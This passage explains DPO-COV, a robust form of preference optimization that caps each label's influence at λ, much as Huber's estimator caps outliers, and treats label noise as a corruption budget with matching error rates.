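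The penalty limits how much any one label can influence the result. In ordinary DPO, each comparison affects the fit with a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If the model is 99% sure that a label is wrong, the weight is 0.99. Solving for the best noise term in each comparison shows that DPO-COV caps this weight at λ, much as Huber's estimator caps the distance of an outlier. With λ = 0.5, that label has about half its usual influence.

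The sizes of the noise terms add up to a total in units of reward, so this model is closer to a corruption budget than to a contamination fraction. A slight bias in every annotator counts as a small amount of noise per comparison, while a label that an adversary sets with certainty would need infinite noise. Chen and colleagues prove error rates for DPO-COV on corrupted data that match the best known rates for clean data. The rates can match only if the total noise grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If every comparison had a noise term of −2, a response that was better by 1 would look worse by 1, however many people compared the two.
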